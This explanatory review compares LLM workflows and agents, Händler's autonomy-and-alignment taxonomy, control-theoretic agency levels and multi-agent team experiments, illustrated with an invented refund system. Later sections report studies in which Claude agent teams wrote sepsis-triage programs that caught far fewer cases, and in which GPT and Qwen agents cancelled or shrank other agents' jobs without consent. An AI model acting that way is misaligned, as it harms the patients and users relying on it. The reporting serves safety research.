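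Version 4 can therefore be classed as either a workflow or an agent. It looks like a workflow if the lead agent divides a complaint once and combines the answers. If the lead reads the first findings and then creates more subagents, it is directing its own process, as an agent does. To classify the system, a buyer would need to know which decisions the lead can revise.

A second difficulty arises when an agent loop runs inside a fixed process. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and sorted them by what drives their main loop. In nine, the model selects the tools and controls the exploration. In two, the surrounding software controls the sequence and calls the model at set points. In another, Prometheus, the model picks tools within each stage, but code chooses the next stage, for instance by checking whether the system has reproduced a bug. *Pairing Matters*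 (2026), which compares lightweight coding agents, puts similar mixtures in a separate group, where the model directs searches through a program and the surrounding software controls the phases.

Statistics about the industry depend on how systems are classified. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 16 of the 20 systems it studied in depth use structured workflows. In one example, an insurance approval agent looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, always in that order, but carries out each subtask on its own. The finding shows that companies fix the main stages, but not how much freedom models have within them.

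The thirteenth system in *Inside the Scaffold*, a coding assistant called Aider, fits neither of Anthropic's definitions because its user controls the loop. The model proposes edits as text and has no tools to call. No developer has written a path through the task, and the model doesn't direct the process. A refund clerk could work the same way, asking a chatbot to summarise a complaint, then to compare it with the policy, then to draft a reply. The clerk would choose every step, with no path set in advance. *Inside the Scaffold* concludes that if the user selects the wrong file, the error is the user's, not the agent's.

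It also matters when the model chooses the path. *NIMO Controller* (2026) presents software for automated laboratories in which a model writes a workflow for the requested experiment. Another program checks the available tools and inputs, the user can edit the plan, and a deterministic executor then runs it. The model chooses the path but cannot change it during the experiment. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats such plan-then-execute designs as a third kind, separate from fixed workflows and from agents that revise their plans as they go. For a refund clerk, this design would allow one review of the whole plan instead of up to ten approvals.

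### What the guides recommend

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works and to add complexity only when it measurably improves results. A single model call with retrieved information and a few examples is often enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable, consistent handling. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, provided the developer has some trust in the model's decisions. Agents cost more, and an early mistake can lead to others, so Anthropic recommends extensive testing in an isolated environment.

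Hugging Face illustrates the choice with a website for surfing trips. If every visitor wants either to search for information or to contact the sales team, ordinary code can handle both. The site needs something more flexible for a visitor who has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late and wants to know whether a Tuesday lesson is still possible with cancellation insurance. The choice depends on how often the coded paths fail. Ou expects most production systems to combine the two approaches, using code for steps with clear requirements and a model for steps with unstructured input.

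Applying this advice to refunds takes a good deal of judgement. The guide describes customer support as a natural field for agents because conversations can go in many directions and software can issue refunds. But a shop with a written policy and three common complaints has a fairly well-defined task, which favours Version 2. Companies also seem to prefer structured workflows. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* said they chose them for control and reliability, and only one of the 20 systems could explore without such constraints, and it ran inside a sandbox. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

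### Fixed and model-chosen paths on the same tasks

Several experiments from 2026 test whether this caution is justified. The broadest, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei et al., 2026), compares hand-written workflows with an agent loop on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. Both used the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 0.64 on correctness and the loop averaged 0.56. The workflows also cost less on every task, averaging $0.70 per 100 cases compared with $1.66 for the loop.

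The workflows had an advantage besides their fixed paths, because people had spent about six weeks refining them on practice data, while the loop ran on a default prompt generated from a description of the task. The result shows that a developer's knowledge of a task is worth encoding, but it is weaker evidence of what a loop could do with equally careful instructions. Simple prompts without tools also reached 0.56 after tuning, which supports the advice to try a single call first.

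The loop still scored higher than the workflow on seven of the 19 tasks. On the one most similar to the refund system, a retail customer-service test, the loop scored 0.56 and the workflow 0.52. The workflow in that test also had more than one path, because a model chose between several variants.

Other customer-service experiments support using more structure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent received the company's whole procedure in a single prompt. For the other, code kept track of the current stage, supplied only the instructions and tools for that stage, and used the tool results to choose the next stage. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the first agent scored 0.564 and the second 0.717.

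Nearly all the difference came from conversations in which something went wrong. When customers supplied every detail and all tools worked, the scores were almost equal, at 0.871 and 0.873. When a tool failed, the agent with the long prompt scored 0.511 and the other scored 0.857, largely because the first tended to carry on despite the failure. The metric favours structure, since any missing, extra or misplaced tool call reduces a conversation's score to zero, even if the customer gets the right outcome. That penalty suits a lender that must check identity before approving a loan, but it is too harsh for a shop that could read the customer's history before or after tracking the parcel.

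Guidance also helped GPT 5.4, a newer model than GPT-4o. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned each company policy into a graph of steps and added a second model to guide the agent. After each customer message, the second model checks the agent's position on the graph and suggests how to proceed. The average share of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62. The agent still chose its own actions, so a developer can gain some of the reliability of a workflow without taking that choice away from the model.

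In document search, whether a model does better than a fixed pipeline depends on which step it controls. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., 2026) compared a fixed search pipeline with a model that decided when and how to search. The model was better at rewording queries, averaging 55.6 on a 100-point measure of search quality against the pipeline's 52.8. The pipeline was better at refining the list of documents, at 49.5 against 43.9, because it had a dedicated program for ranking them. The model-directed version also took 1.5 times as long and used 3.3 times as many input tokens, which vendors charge for.

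The strongest evidence for model-chosen paths comes from robot navigation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, had models follow written directions through simulated buildings. Two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, determined when to query the model and how to use its answers. In the agent loop, the model itself determined when to look, move and stop. Some loops offered only basic movements, and others offered "waypoints", suggested destinations from a separately trained program that SmartWay also uses. These are the percentages of 100 routes completed successfully:

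| Model | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Loop with basic movements | Loop with waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 54 | 46 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45 | 58 | 57 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 69 | 82 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 62 | 83 | 81 |

Zhou and colleagues compare the workflows with the loop that had only basic movements, and conclude that stronger models do better when they direct the process. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in the workflows, while the two Claude models scored 13 to 21 points lower in them. But in that comparison, only the workflows had waypoints. When the loop had waypoints too, GPT-5.5 also did better in the loop than in either workflow, by at least 13 points. Much of the workflows' apparent benefit for the weaker model may therefore have come from the waypoints rather than the fixed path.

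Several settings in the navigation study had only one run, and the systems differed in how they managed the model's earlier observations. The results also may not carry over to tasks such as paying refunds, where a mistake can be harder to undo than a robot's wrong turn. They still suggest that workflows built around older models can limit newer ones, so a developer who chose a fixed path in 2024 has reason to test it again.

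For the refund shop, the price of the model calls would hardly matter. In the retail test by Kumar and colleagues, the loop cost just over two cents more per conversation than the workflow. Paying a clerk to approve up to ten tool calls per complaint, as Version 3 requires, would cost far more.

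## Händler's grid of autonomy and alignment

Anthropic's division and the control-flow scales give each system a single value, even if its parts differ. In Version 4 of the refund system, for example, the lead agent invents its own subtasks but cannot add to its eight tools. In 2023, Händler made an early attempt to score the parts of a multi-agent system separately, giving each part one score for autonomy and another for what the taxonomy calls alignment.

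### Autonomy from the architect

According to Händler, three parties can decide how a multi-agent system operates: its users, its LLM agents, and the system architect, through rules written in advance. The autonomy score measures how far decisions have moved from the architect's rules to the agents. It has three levels:

- **Level 0, static.** The agents follow the architect's rules and cannot change them. The rules may still contain alternatives and loops.
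- **Level 1, adaptive.** The agents adjust how the system works within a framework that the architect supplies, for instance by adapting a prompt template.
- **Level 2, self-organising.** The agents devise their own way of working. The architect may still provide very general infrastructure, as long as the agents can modify it.

Händler distinguishes autonomy from automation. A system automates a task if it carries it out without human input, but it is autonomous only if it also makes the decisions about the task. Version 1 is therefore highly automated but has almost no autonomy.

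The wording is not perfectly consistent, because one passage describes autonomous agents as working without human supervision as well as without predefined rules. The criteria for the levels, however, all concern what the architect has fixed, not whether a user intervenes. A system could therefore count as self-organising even if a user corrected it every minute. Measuring independence from the user requires a separate scale, such as the one by Feng and colleagues.

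### Alignment as steering

In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system's behaviour matches human intentions, values or goals. Händler acknowledges this meaning but grades something narrower, namely who can steer the system and when:

- **Level 0, integrated.** The architect builds in all the constraints, and users cannot alter them.
- **Level 1, user-guided.** Users can set preferences or limits before a run starts.
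- **Level 2, real-time responsive.** Users can adjust the system's behaviour during a run, and the system may ask them for decisions at critical points.

The order reflects how much each person knows. An architect cannot foresee every user's task, and users do not know all the ways their instructions might be misunderstood, some of which appear only once the agents are working.

A high alignment score does not mean a system behaves well. If a dishonest clerk could redirect Version 4 during a run to pay the clerk's friends, its alignment score would rise to 2. A system that always did what its users wanted, but had no settings, would score 0. Händler accepts that the levels do not reflect the quality or effectiveness of the controls. The levels also leave out the training of the underlying model, where much work on alignment in the usual sense takes place.

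The two sets of levels form a grid of nine cells:

| Alignment | Static autonomy | Adaptive autonomy | Self-organising autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time responsive | User-supervised automation | User-collaborative adaptation | User-responsive autonomy |
| User-guided | User-guided automation | User-guided adaptation | User-guided autonomy |
| Integrated | Rule-driven automation | Pre-configured adaptation | Bounded autonomy |

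The top right cell is not a target. For a routine task with predictable inputs, Händler expects rule-driven automation to be more reliable.

### Twelve aspects of seven projects

Händler applies the grid to 12 aspects of a system instead of the system as a whole. The aspects belong to four viewpoints, adapted from Philippe Kruchten's 1995 model for describing software from several sides. Each aspect can fall in any of nine cells, which gives 108 aspect-cell pairs and 9¹², or about 282 billion, possible profiles of a system.

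Händler tested the taxonomy by scoring seven open-source projects: Auto-GPT, BabyAGI, SuperAGI, AgentGPT, HuggingGPT, MetaGPT and CAMEL. He based the scores on documentation, research papers, source code and direct use of each system.

HuggingGPT and CAMEL make a good contrast. In HuggingGPT, one central model plans a task and picks specialised models, such as image or speech models, from Hugging Face's large collection to carry it out. CAMEL has two agents that play roles chosen by the user. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, in strict alternation. In each pair of scores below, autonomy comes first and alignment second:

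| Viewpoint | Aspect | HuggingGPT | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task management | Decomposition: turning the goal into tasks | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| | Orchestration: distributing the tasks | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Synthesis: combining the results | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Collaboration | Communication protocol: exchanging messages | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Prompt engineering: writing and adapting prompts | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| | Action management: delegating, doing and checking work | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
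| Agent composition | Agent generation: creating agents | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| | Role definition: giving agents their roles | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| | Memory use: storing and recalling information | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Network management: arranging who is linked to whom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Context | Resource integration: making tools and data available | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Resource use: choosing and applying them | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

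HuggingGPT is at least as autonomous as CAMEL on every aspect, but CAMEL gives its users some influence over three aspects and HuggingGPT gives them none. Händler concludes that HuggingGPT tends towards bounded autonomy.

All seven systems received both 0s and 2s for autonomy, which is the best argument for scoring parts separately, since a single score would have hidden this range. All seven were self-organising when they broke a goal into tasks, and six were self-organising in managing actions and using resources. Architects kept much tighter control over the structure around these activities. Six of the seven systems scored 0 on each of communication, memory, network management and resource integration.

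Händler sees the fixed parts as a restraint on the free ones. For instance, an agent may choose its tools freely, but only from those that the architect has installed. Mixing fixed and free parts can also cause trouble. An agent might plan a task around a data source that the rules don't allow it to connect to. Händler saw some runs reach dead ends and others loop endlessly, including conversations between two agents that never finished. Händler suggests mixed levels as a likely cause, but did not test this by varying the levels.

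The main conclusion was that users had too little control. Of the 84 alignment scores for the seven systems, 72 were 0, 12 were 1 and none were 2. But this result depends on how the taxonomy treats approvals. Auto-GPT could ask its user to authorise each step and still scored 0 throughout, apparently because the user could only allow or halt a step, not change the plan. The written definition of level 2 includes user decisions at critical points, which seems to cover Auto-GPT's approvals.

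Händler also recommended giving agents more freedom to organise their own collaboration. *Drop The Hierarchy And Roles* (2026) provides some support for this, from an experiment with 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. A design in which agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did better than central coordination. In the taxonomy's terms, this design combined low autonomy in one aspect with high autonomy in another, so a single autonomy level could not describe it.

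### Refund Versions 1 and 4

The scores below come from applying the published criteria to the invented refund system. The shop counts as the architect because it built the software, and the clerk counts as the user.

| Aspect | Autonomy of Version 1 | Autonomy of Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0: the code contains the steps | 2: the lead agent invents the subtasks |
| Orchestration | 0: the code calls the model in a set order | 2: the lead decides who does what |
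| Synthesis | 0: the code passes each result on | 2: the lead weighs the findings |
| Communication protocol | 0: the agents exchange no messages of their own | 0 or 1: it depends on whether the lead can ask follow-up questions |
| Prompt engineering | 0: the code fills in templates | 2: the lead writes instructions for subagents |
| Action management | 0: the code carries out each action | 2: the agents choose their own actions |
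| Agent generation | 0: the model calls are fixed | 2: the lead creates subagents when it needs them |
| Role definition | 0: the prompts set the roles | 2: the lead sets the roles |
| Memory use | 0: the code selects what to keep | Unknown: the description doesn't say |
| Network management | 0: the chain never changes | 1: the lead can add subagents around itself |
| Resource integration | 0: the shop connects the database and payments | 0: the shop supplies eight tools |
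| Resource use | 0: the code uses them at set points | 2: the agents pick from the eight tools |

Version 1 is rule-driven automation throughout. A model's verdict determines whether the code pays, but level 0 allows alternatives that the architect has written. Version 4 is mostly bounded autonomy, with eight ratings of 2, as many as HuggingGPT has.

Versions 1 and 4 both score 0 for alignment on every aspect. Version 1 has no clerk, while the clerk in Version 4 can stop the system but cannot redirect it, much like a user of Auto-GPT. This difference is important for a shop worried about fraud, but the 24 scores do not reflect it. Version 3 is also hard to place. Its clerk approves every tool call, which scores 0 if Auto-GPT is the precedent and arguably 2 under the written definition.

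The profile also says nothing about action scope. If the shop removed the payment tool from Version 4, every score would stay the same.

Unlike the label "agent", the profile shows where Version 4 has freedom. The agents decide how to divide the work but not which tools they have. A developer who wanted to restrain the system could therefore shorten the list of tools without changing the lead agent.

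### The cost of 24 scores

One person assigned all 168 scores for the seven projects, so there is no way to know how many another expert would change. CAMEL scores 2 for both prompt engineering and action management in the text, but 1 for both in the table. Händler's shorter conference version, *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures*, has the same table, so the error is probably in the text.

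More scores do not always distinguish more systems, either. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI have the same 24 scores, although BabyAGI has an extra agent for working with outside resources and lets users set a few limits on the model. On decomposition, all seven projects scored 2 for autonomy, and only AgentGPT differed on alignment, with a 1.

The seven projects also date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Code, whose users can decide in advance which actions need permission, would probably score at least 1 for alignment on several aspects. Händler expected the taxonomy to need updates. The general levels are easier to reuse than the scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) sorts LLM systems into adaptive and self-organising autonomy, the same names as Händler's upper two levels, but it lists one reference under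 both.

Weber calls the taxonomy the closest earlier work to the survey of seven forms, but objects that it "covers one class of systems". The only system assessed outside that class is Zapier, a workflow automation tool that Händler included only for contrast. Zapier's scores support the objection. It received 0 for every aspect of agent composition because it has no LLM agents to compose. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a 0 means that the architect fixed something or that it does not exist.

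Zapier also had seven user-guided aspects, more than any of the agent projects. Händler warns against reading this as better alignment, since Zapier's users have to write the steps before it can do anything.

Weber relates the alignment scores to user control and the autonomy scores to the number of agent calls a task needs. Autonomy and the number of calls are only loosely related. For example, CAMEL's two agents follow a rigid pattern but may need many calls to finish a conversation.

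### Eslami and Yu's five levels

Whereas Händler's levels rest on verbal criteria, Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define similar levels mathematically. Their field is control theory, the study of systems that measure their own behaviour and correct it, as a car's cruise control does. They rank a system by what it may change about its own control arrangement while it is running. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it:

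| Level | What the system may change | Main design rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None beyond ordinary control design |
| 2 | Its internal settings and memory | Limit how fast the settings change |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | Leave enough time between switches |
| 4 | How its components are connected | Limit how often the connections change |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | Keep the combined effect of all changes within one budget |

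Eslami and Yu call this authority "agency", which is close to what Händler calls autonomy. They reserve "autonomy" for operating without outside intervention, which even a completely fixed controller can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) instead adapts its levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and uses "agency" for action scope.

By these definitions, Version 1 of the refund system is at level 1. Version 4 is at level 4 because its lead agent changes the set of connected agents. Versions 2 and 3 would both be at level 3, because choosing once among three branches and choosing ten times among eight tools both count as selecting a ready-made strategy.

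The formal version makes it possible to calculate how several kinds of change interact. Eslami and Yu show that a system will settle at its target if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

Here γ is the rate at which the system would settle if its control arrangement stayed the same. The terms on the right are the disturbances from adjusting settings, revising goals and designs, delay, switching strategies and rearranging components. The speeds of adjustment and revision are ρ and η, the longest total delay is τ, and the average times between switches and between rearrangements are T₁ and T₂. The other constants measure how much each kind of change disturbs the system.

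One simulation had a γ of 0.609. Slow adjustment, a short delay and four seconds between switches reduced this by 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, leaving a margin of 0.217, and the system settled. With much faster adjustment, a longer delay and only 0.4 seconds between switches, the reductions totaled 5.271, and the system became unstable. Both strategies were stable on their own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

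Händler described similar dangers in words, as dependencies between parts with different levels of autonomy. An engineer can use the inequality to work out how much slower one kind of change must become to allow for another. It also suggests remedies, such as switching strategies only when the case for switching exceeds a threshold by a clear margin.

The guarantee applies to a single agent that controls a physical system, and it requires constants that Eslami and Yu admit may be hard to establish for LLMs. Their model sets ambiguity in language to zero. The condition is conservative, so a system that fails it may still be stable. The simulations used small systems of equations and no LLM. Even a valid guarantee would show only that a system settles at its target, which could be a bad one.

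A refund shop could use the five levels, but it would struggle to apply the inequality. Its software has no physical state that should settle at a target, Version 4 has several agents, and much of the work is interpreting ambiguous customer messages.

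## Five ways of connecting agents, tested in a controlled experiment

Händler's profile scores how freely agents can rearrange their connections, but not whether one arrangement works better than another. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to four kinds of team. The latest version of their study, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

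### Who may message whom

Kim and colleagues define each arrangement mainly by which agents can send messages to which others. The link counts below are for a team of five workers:

| Architecture | Who may message whom | How the team reaches an answer | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody, because one agent works alone | The agent answers | 0 |
| Independent | Each worker sends its result to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the results without comparing them | 5 |
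| Centralised | An orchestrator and each worker message each other | The orchestrator checks and combines results over several rounds | 5 |
| Decentralised | Every worker messages every other worker | The workers debate until they agree | 10 |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, plus some workers message each other | The orchestrator combines results after the workers confer | 6 to 15 |

A hub with n workers needs n links, one per worker. If n peers are all linked to each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five peers and 45 for ten. More links can raise the cost because each message lengthens another agent's prompt. In one round with five workers, a hub sends five instructions and receives five reports, for a total of 10 messages. If five peers each read a message from each of the other four, they read 20.

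Links only show where messages can go, and agents may use one link many times and another never. The main experiment also used teams of three workers, and a hub with three workers has as many links as three peers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the overhead of the two designs diverges as teams grow.

### Gains and losses by type of task

The experiment used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On an index of general ability, they ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. All nine attempted four sets of tasks in all five arrangements. Only eight attempted two further sets, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7.

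Kim and colleagues kept the tools and task instructions the same and aimed to give every arrangement the same computing budget. According to the study's appendix, however, a single agent could take ten steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them, so the budgets look less equal than intended. The extra steps would tend to favour the teams, so the results where teams did worse are more convincing than those where they did better.

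The last three columns show the change relative to a single agent, averaged over the models:

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
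| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

In the sixth set, Terminal-Bench, agents used a computer's command line. Independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent, and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Over all the tasks and teams, the average change from a single agent was −0.3%.

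Records of the runs suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks can be divided among agents more usefully than others. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs took almost no work. In the financial tasks, different agents could usefully research regulation, company filings and business operations at the same time.

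Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. Their general measure of task complexity is a much weaker predictor of whether teams help, since the financial and Minecraft tasks have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419). The score also partly reflects how badly teams did on each task, so a developer could not calculate it before trying a team.

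Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is the study's most robust statistical finding, but it does not reliably predict individual results. In office work, a decentralised team did better than a single agent that scored 62.9%. On Terminal-Bench, a centralised team did worse than a single agent, even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

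In the refund system, a simple complaint resembles the Minecraft tasks, because each step depends on the one before. A suspicious claim is more like financial analysis, since separate agents can examine different pieces of evidence. The lead agent in Version 4 is therefore right to create subagents only for some complaints, provided it can tell which ones need them.

### Overhead and the spread of errors

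A turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. Kim and colleagues measured how many turns each arrangement took and how errors spread:

| Architecture | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with a single agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
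| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

In a January 2026 blog post about the first version of the study, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. This figure estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced, and is not a ratio of wrong answers. The table that includes it also lists success rates of 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents, so the teams failed only 1.18 times as often (63.0% against 53.4%).

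The contrast between independent and centralised teams is still informative, because both have one link per worker and their diagrams differ only in their arrows. The orchestrator in a centralised team checks the workers' results, whereas the aggregator in an independent team only joins them together. Agents overlooked earlier information in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. An aggregator that compared answers or took a vote might have done better with the same connections.

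Hybrid teams had the most ways to exchange information but also the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams and 3.2% for decentralised ones.

From these results, Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

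This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent's share of a fixed budget leaves too little for reasoning. However, in their own smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams built software applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, though total token use still rose with every agent added.

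### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the LLM's ability, the task, the number of agents and measures of coordination. On results left out of the fitting, the model explained 37.3% of the variation, or 41.3% with a different measure of the LLM's ability. The first version of the study, which covered 180 combinations and four task sets, reported 51.3%.

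The coordination measures add little to these predictions. A version with four parameters, based on general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, already explained 36.0%. The full model, with 20 parameters, has the highest score of the four versions compared on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, yet Kim and colleagues describe the full model as the best by this criterion.

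The model does better at ranking arrangements than at predicting exact success rates. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 20% for a random guess. But those combinations came from the same task sets as the rest. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer LLMs on the online search tasks, the model wrongly predicted for each one that a hybrid team would do best. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 0.39, worse than even a single agent, which scored 0.45.

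The study cannot isolate the effect of connections, because each topology came with its own way of checking and combining answers. It also used the same prompts throughout, so better prompts might change the ranking. Two of the task sets had only 20 tasks each, so individual results on them are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points. With only six task sets, several broader patterns lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same set.

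### A team in which nobody is responsible for safety

A team can complete its task and still cause harm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided a software project into eight parts and assigned them to the programmers, who could not message one another. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models.

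In one project, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating those 27 and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

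Teams chose less safety than single agents, but the gap varied greatly by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second project, a news recommender that had to attract views while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from a single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

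Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis project, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they explained 84% of it. In the recommender project, they explained 16%. Neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. The model that read the records also had access to how each run ended, although it had to support its findings with quotations.

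The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. These are the average gains in safety score over the original team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer becomes safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| The manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| A safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
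| A single agent replaces the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, but needed no new connections. The group chat let all 36 pairs of agents message each other directly, which no pair could do in the original team. The lead still improved safety about twice as much as the chat in the sepsis project, but it made little difference in the recommender project without the specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help in either project, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

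A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, gave similar results for Opus 4.1, but most other models had smaller gaps to close. All the models came from Anthropic. The safety scores also measure priorities more than skill, since a program could catch more sepsis cases just by treating more people.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The programmers had a common employer, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people who share a limited resource. It compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had an agent, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

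In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged into the same software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, which then had to rebook the patients they displaced. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best possible outcome:

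| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips for which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

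The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, scoring 81.0% compared with 69.5% with messages, on the runs available for both conditions. The agents without messages could still read shared patient notes, so they were not completely cut off from one another.

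A different problem in larger teams was inactivity. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A diagram of who can send messages would look the same for all these teams, and it would not show that any agent could cancel another's work.

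It would also not show whether a message arrived in time. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94–99% of completed runs, but the request was in its prompt when it ordered in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. When only a lead agent could place the order, they honoured 47%, so a lead was not a general remedy.

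In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. These instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, which was better than the coordinator did without them.

The comparison with a coordinator changes more than the topology, because a coordinator sees every request in one place and has no individual client to favour. It may be impossible to appoint one when the agents belong to strangers. The results support using a single agent where one organisation controls the whole system, as the refund shop does, but they give less guidance for a marketplace.

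### What counts as a connection

These experiments show that roles, permissions and checking procedures can change the results even when the connections stay the same, so a useful profile would record them alongside the topology. For Version 4 of the refund system, the profile would record that every subagent has the payment tool and that no agent is responsible for checking a payment before it goes out. If the shop gave the tool to only one agent and made that agent responsible for the final check, the diagram would not change, but two subagents could no longer pay the same claim.

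Even which agents count as connected depends on how a link is defined. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including shared files. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their original team as a hub, because the programmers could not message one another. But the programmers worked in the same folder and could read each other's code, so under Reid and colleagues' definition they were all connected. Reid and colleagues also ask which organisational boundary a link crosses, because a company can control links between its own agents but may have no agreement with the owner of an agent on the open web.

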